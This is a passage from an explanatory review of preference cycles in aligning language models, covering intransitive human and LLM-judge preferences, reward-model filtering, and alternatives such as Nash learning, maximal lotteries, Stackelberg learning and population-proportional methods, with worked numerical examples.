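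Large collections of human preferences may be unable to provide the number either. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if its score is higher. Each comment has one score, so these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the individual voters preferred.

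Jahan and colleagues measured how often language models used as judges produced cycles. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They call a set of three answers testable only if two of the judgements form a chain, such as a over b and b over c. If their percentages cover only testable sets, a judge that tossed coins would have a rate of 50%, compared with 25% across all sets. In that case, and assuming the answers were in no particular order, the three rates would correspond to about 2% to 6% of all sets of three.

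Some of these cycles could come from the order in which the judge saw the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle if it saw the pairs as (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a). When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers, accuracy fell by almost two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but hardly changed for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results is a simpler remedy for order effects than a cyclic reward model.

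Language models can also have cyclic preferences about what to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then answer it. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Leaving out models that strongly favoured the option in one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. For a second set of choices, between professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened it to −0.25, which was no longer statistically significant.

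More capable models also had stronger preferences, so many of the cycles that disappeared were probably errors, as with Yamada's hungry monkeys. Wang and colleagues argue that the cause doesn't matter for coherence, since choices that depend on position are incoherent too. But it does matter for choosing a reward model, because random errors and position effects require better data, while a stable cycle requires a different model. Wang and colleagues also measured no human baseline, so their trend can't fill the gap in the human data.

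Without a human rate, it is reasonable to start with the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million comparisons, selected 26 million, and trained a series of reward models using only the Bradley-Terry objective. In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled more using the human judgements as examples. In the second, the researchers kept a comparison without further checks if the current reward model agreed with it confidently enough.

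A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't confidently agree with all three preferences in a cycle. At least one of them must fail the consistency check in the second step, even if the person would repeat that judgement. The filter therefore treats every cycle as a possible error.

The results so far favour this approach. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, Skywork's earlier single-score model, built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same comparisons as the hybrid, reaches 71.8% on RewardBench 2. The hybrid reaches 70.95%, though the two teams may have trained and scored their models differently. A new model of similar size, trained on the filtered data, reaches 78.2%. It is built on a different language model, so the data may not account for all of the improvement, but the improvement is several times larger than the hybrid's.

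These scores can't show what the filter removed. If people's preferences consistently form a cycle, like the one among brief, thorough and friendly answers, a check against one score will tend to flag whichever preference fits the scores worst. Anyone studying cycles should therefore use the unfiltered comparisons, with a record of who made each one.

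## Choose an option when every option loses to another

A model such as the General Preference Model can predict which of two answers a person will prefer, even when the preferences form a cycle. But these predictions don't settle which answer to give. A utility function does, because the answer with the highest number beats all the others. In a cycle, whichever answer the person gets, they would have preferred another.

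Game theory's usual solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the mixture on average.

### The equilibrium of a cycle

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws paper, rock and scissors with probabilities P, R and S, and the opponent knows these probabilities but not the next throw. The opponent's chance of winning minus the chance of losing is R − S with paper, S − P with rock and P − R with scissors. No throw wins more often than it loses if R ≤ S, S ≤ P and P ≤ R. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the player should use each throw a third of the time. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

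An uneven cycle needs uneven probabilities. Let p(a,b) = 0.6, p(b,c) = 0.7 and p(c,a) = 0.8. The winning margin is the share who choose the winner minus the share who choose the loser, so a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.4, and c beats a by 0.6. If a mixture contains the options with weights w(a), w(b) and w(c), the average margin of each option against it is:

- for a, 0.2 × w(b) − 0.6 × w(c)
- for b, 0.4 × w(c) − 0.2 × w(a)
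- for c, 0.6 × w(a) − 0.4 × w(b)

All three are zero when w(b) is three times w(c) and w(a) is twice w(c). The weights must add up to 1, so they are 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. In any three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here b has the largest weight because c beats a by the largest margin, and b beats c.

Always choosing b would be worse in one respect, since a would beat it 60% of the time. The mixture wins exactly half the time against each of the three options.

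The Borda scores give a different order. Options b and c tie at 55%, and a has only 40%, yet the equilibrium puts twice as much weight on a as on c. The Borda score counts c's results against a and b equally, and c scores well because it beats a so heavily. In the equilibrium, b appears more often than a, and c usually loses to b.

The two rules also respond differently to duplicates. If someone adds an exact copy of a, c has two opponents it usually beats, so its Borda score rises to 63%, while b's falls to 50%. The equilibrium weights of b and c stay the same, and the two copies split a's weight of one third. This difference matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

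### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists call this kind of mixture a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn in 1984. Let M(x,y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

sum over x and y of π(x) × π′(y) × M(x,y) ≥ 0

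In the three-voter Condorcet cycle every margin is one vote, so the maximal lottery gives each option a third.

The maximal lottery always chooses a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by a majority, but a standard reward model may not score it highest. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins only six, because everyone prefers red to green. Since fitted scores follow the Borda order, a language model trained to maximise them would answer "red", though it would answer "blue" if green had been left out of the comparisons.

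Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure of the reward model. That is fair if the aim is to follow the majority. But a group looking for a compromise might prefer red, because red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people out of five.

In a perfectly balanced cycle, the fitted scores should be equal, but random variation in training will put one option slightly ahead. A language model trained hard enough will then give that answer nearly every time.

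### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the equilibrium to language models. They first train a preference model, which reads a prompt with two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for the best policy, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. The objective is

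maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π, π′)

The solution is guaranteed to win at least half the time when people compare its answers with any other policy's. No higher guarantee is possible, because any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that such a policy exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives "von Neumann winner" as another name for the solution.

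During training, the language model and an opponent answer the same prompt, and the model's reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer its answer to the opponent's. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, so the developer doesn't have to store every earlier version.

The guarantee holds only if the preference model predicts people's choices correctly, and it is exact only without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. It also covers only the average over the draw, so if the policy for the uneven cycle happens to produce a, people would still choose c over that answer 80% of the time.

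An average can also hide disagreement. If two rivals are equally common, an answer that always beats one and always loses to the other has the same win rate as an answer that beats each half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving extra weight to the worst outcomes so that training treats the two answers differently.

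Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than the answer with the highest reward does. In their example, one group prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, b has the highest reward, so a model that maximises reward always answers b. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always answers a. The equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c hardly change, from 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

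This stability depends on the cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with only two answers, if 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. A shift of two percentage points reverses this completely. The equilibrium randomises when majorities conflict, which does not ensure that minorities are represented.

### When the equilibrium has to be random

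In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025; not the Skywork-Reward-V2 team) use probability theory to try to work out how often majorities conflict. They assume that each labeller has a strict ranking and that no majority vote is tied.

The paper first proves that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. This applies the theorem about utility functions on finite sets to majority preferences. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, not only the Bradley-Terry model. Even when such scores exist, ordinary training may fail to find them, as in the example with the colours.

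They also show that the equilibrium policy must randomise exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle is therefore necessary but not sufficient for randomising. If a fourth answer beats a, b and c, the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth answer, however strongly the other three cycle.

For three answers, Liu and colleagues generated imaginary populations by randomly choosing the share that held each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. For more than three answers, they first assume that every labeller picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

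By a rough calculation, three such labellers have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle on any given three answers. Thirty answers can be divided into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 44%. With 300 answers, it is more than 99%.

A Condorcet winner becomes rarer as the number of answers grows. With three labellers, the probability of having one is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely.

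Random rankings poorly describe how people judge answers, because they make a correct answer as likely to come last as first. Liu and colleagues therefore extend both results to the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight. A labeller makes a first choice, picking each answer with probability proportional to its weight, then makes a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on.

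The extension still relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the largest weight is never more than a fixed multiple of the smallest, however many answers there are. This implies that as the number of answers grows, each labeller becomes almost certain to rank something other than the best answer first. That might be reasonable for opening lines of a poem, but not for a question with one correct answer and a million wrong ones.

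The second is that the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of answers grows. In the Luce model, the probability that a labeller ranks a above b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model can fit the population as a whole perfectly. If the weights differ, cycles arise only because a small panel can disagree with the population it came from. For example, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and 101 labellers less than 0.1% of the time.

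Liu and colleagues defend fixing the number of labellers by noting that labellers are limited and a language model's possible answers are not. That is true, but under their own model, asking more people would remove most of these cycles. Their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences needs evidence of cycles that remain in large groups, and the probability calculations don't provide any.

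### A divided group and an undecided person

A lottery makes more sense for a group than for an individual. If three equally large groups each have a different favourite, choosing each favourite a third of the time treats the groups equally. Many people use the same language model, so the choices can even out over many conversations.

The pizza eater gains much less from the lottery. Before the draw, they don't prefer any topping to the lottery more than half the time. But once the lottery has given them onions, they want mushrooms, just as they would if they had picked onions themselves, so they could choose any topping and be no worse off.

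The usual reason for randomising in rock-paper-scissors also doesn't apply to the pizza order, because no opponent is trying to exploit it. Koriyama and Liang (2026) object to Nash learning on similar grounds in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They consider training a language model against the worst possible opponent pessimistic and doubt that this is always the right goal.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) objects to randomness where people need consistent answers. Someone who asks twice about the dose of a medicine should not get different answers because labellers' preferences formed a cycle.

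### Other ways to choose

Several recent papers propose alternatives, which the table compares on two cycles. The first is the uneven cycle, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The second comes from a population in which 40% of people rank the options abc, 35% rank them bca and 25% rank them cab, so 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a.

| | Uneven cycle | Population of 40%, 35% and 25% |
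|---|---|---|
| **Highest Borda score** | b and c tie | b |
| **Nash equilibrium** | a 33%, b 50%, c 17% | a 50%, b 20%, c 30% |
| **Sequential choice** | b, then a | a, then c |
| **Markov chain** | a 31%, b 35%, c 34% | a 34%, b 34%, c 32% |
| **Population-proportional** | a 22%, b 44%, c 33% | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% |

In the second cycle, the equilibrium gives b only a 20% chance of being chosen, although 35% of people like it best. It gives c a higher chance than the share of people who like c best.

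#### Answer first, then improve

In Stackelberg learning, a leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and responds with whatever beats it. Expecting this, the leader picks the answer that loses by the least. In the uneven cycle, that answer is b, which wins 40% of the time against a, its strongest rival. The leader doesn't need to randomise, because the follower will see the answer anyway.

The follower is useful when someone can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose the population is evenly divided among the rankings abc, bca and cab, and a user whose favourite is a keeps asking until they get it. If each answer is drawn independently from the Nash equilibrium, they have a 56% chance of getting a within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. If the first answer is random and the follower chooses the later ones, the chances rise to 67% and 100%.

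With only three options, though, a program that never repeated an answer would do just as well. The follower could be more useful when there are too many possible answers to try. A user whose own preferences form the cycle might never stop asking, like the diner who keeps switching between toppings on a menu.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They scored the answers with a preference model estimated from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The leader's answers were about level with those from Nash learning (50.3%), while the follower's scored 59.4% against Nash learning and 60.5% against the leader. A second attempt alone did not help the Nash-trained model, which scored only 49.3% against its own first answers when asked to improve them.

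In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the follower again did better than the leader on a benchmark of preferred answers. But it followed checkable instructions 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the leader. These experiments show that a model can learn to revise its answers, but they don't show how much preference cycles contributed to the gain.

#### Keep revising at random

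Koriyama and Liang turn revision into a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The language model gives an answer x, then draws a new answer y with probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(p(y,x) − 1/2)

The new answer replaces x, and the process repeats. Answers that people prefer to the current one become more likely, and each answer's long-run share stabilizes.

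The table's figures assume that all three answers were initially equally likely. Each probability stays close to a third because the formula changes it only slightly. A Nash equilibrium with an equally strong penalty for moving away from the original model gives the same percentages for the uneven cycle. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods nearly agree when the preferences are close to differences between scores.

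They also prove that the chain settles faster when the cyclic remainder, the part of the preferences that scores cannot represent, is smaller. In the uneven cycle, the three values of p − 1/2 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the cyclic remainder is 0.2. In this case, each step removes at least 80% of the remaining distance to the final shares.

A developer could make the revisions stronger by multiplying the exponent. In the limit, the chain always moves to the answer that beats the current one, so it goes round the cycle and spends a third of its time on each answer, whatever the margins, instead of reaching the equilibrium of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A user searching for a favourite among three evenly supported answers would find it in two attempts on average by going round the cycle, compared with three by drawing independently.

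#### Answer in proportion to the population

Kim and colleagues want the language model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data cannot always show what share of people rank each answer first, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same pairwise choices.

The data set an upper limit on the share of people who have each option as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is a must prefer it to every rival, so if only 20% choose a over c, at most 20% can have a as their favourite. The method calculates this limit for each option and scales the limits to add up to 1. In the second cycle, the limits equal the true shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, so the method recovers them exactly.

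In the uneven cycle, the limits are 20%, 40% and 30%, which add up to only 90%. Everyone with a ranking has a favourite, so no population of such people could have produced these choices. The choices also violate the triangle inequality, because 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 sum to 2.1, which is more than the 2 it allows. The method still returns an answer, but its percentages no longer estimate shares of a population.

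Proportional answers are less popular overall, even when the shares are real. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred a reward model's recommendations to a random film 78% of the time, Nash learning's recommendations 77% of the time, and proportional recommendations 60% of the time. But the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its share of fans would justify, while the other two methods gave some films with fans no probability at all.

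Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both always choose a Condorcet winner and guarantee each group some representation. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a method that always chooses the Condorcet winner never gives the second answer. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves their method from proportional answers towards always choosing the option with the highest limit, which is also the option the Stackelberg leader would pick.

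The right setting depends on the question. On matters of taste, such as film recommendations, a model can reasonably give a minority's favourite some of the time. But if 10% of labellers prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a proportional model would give that answer to about one user in ten.
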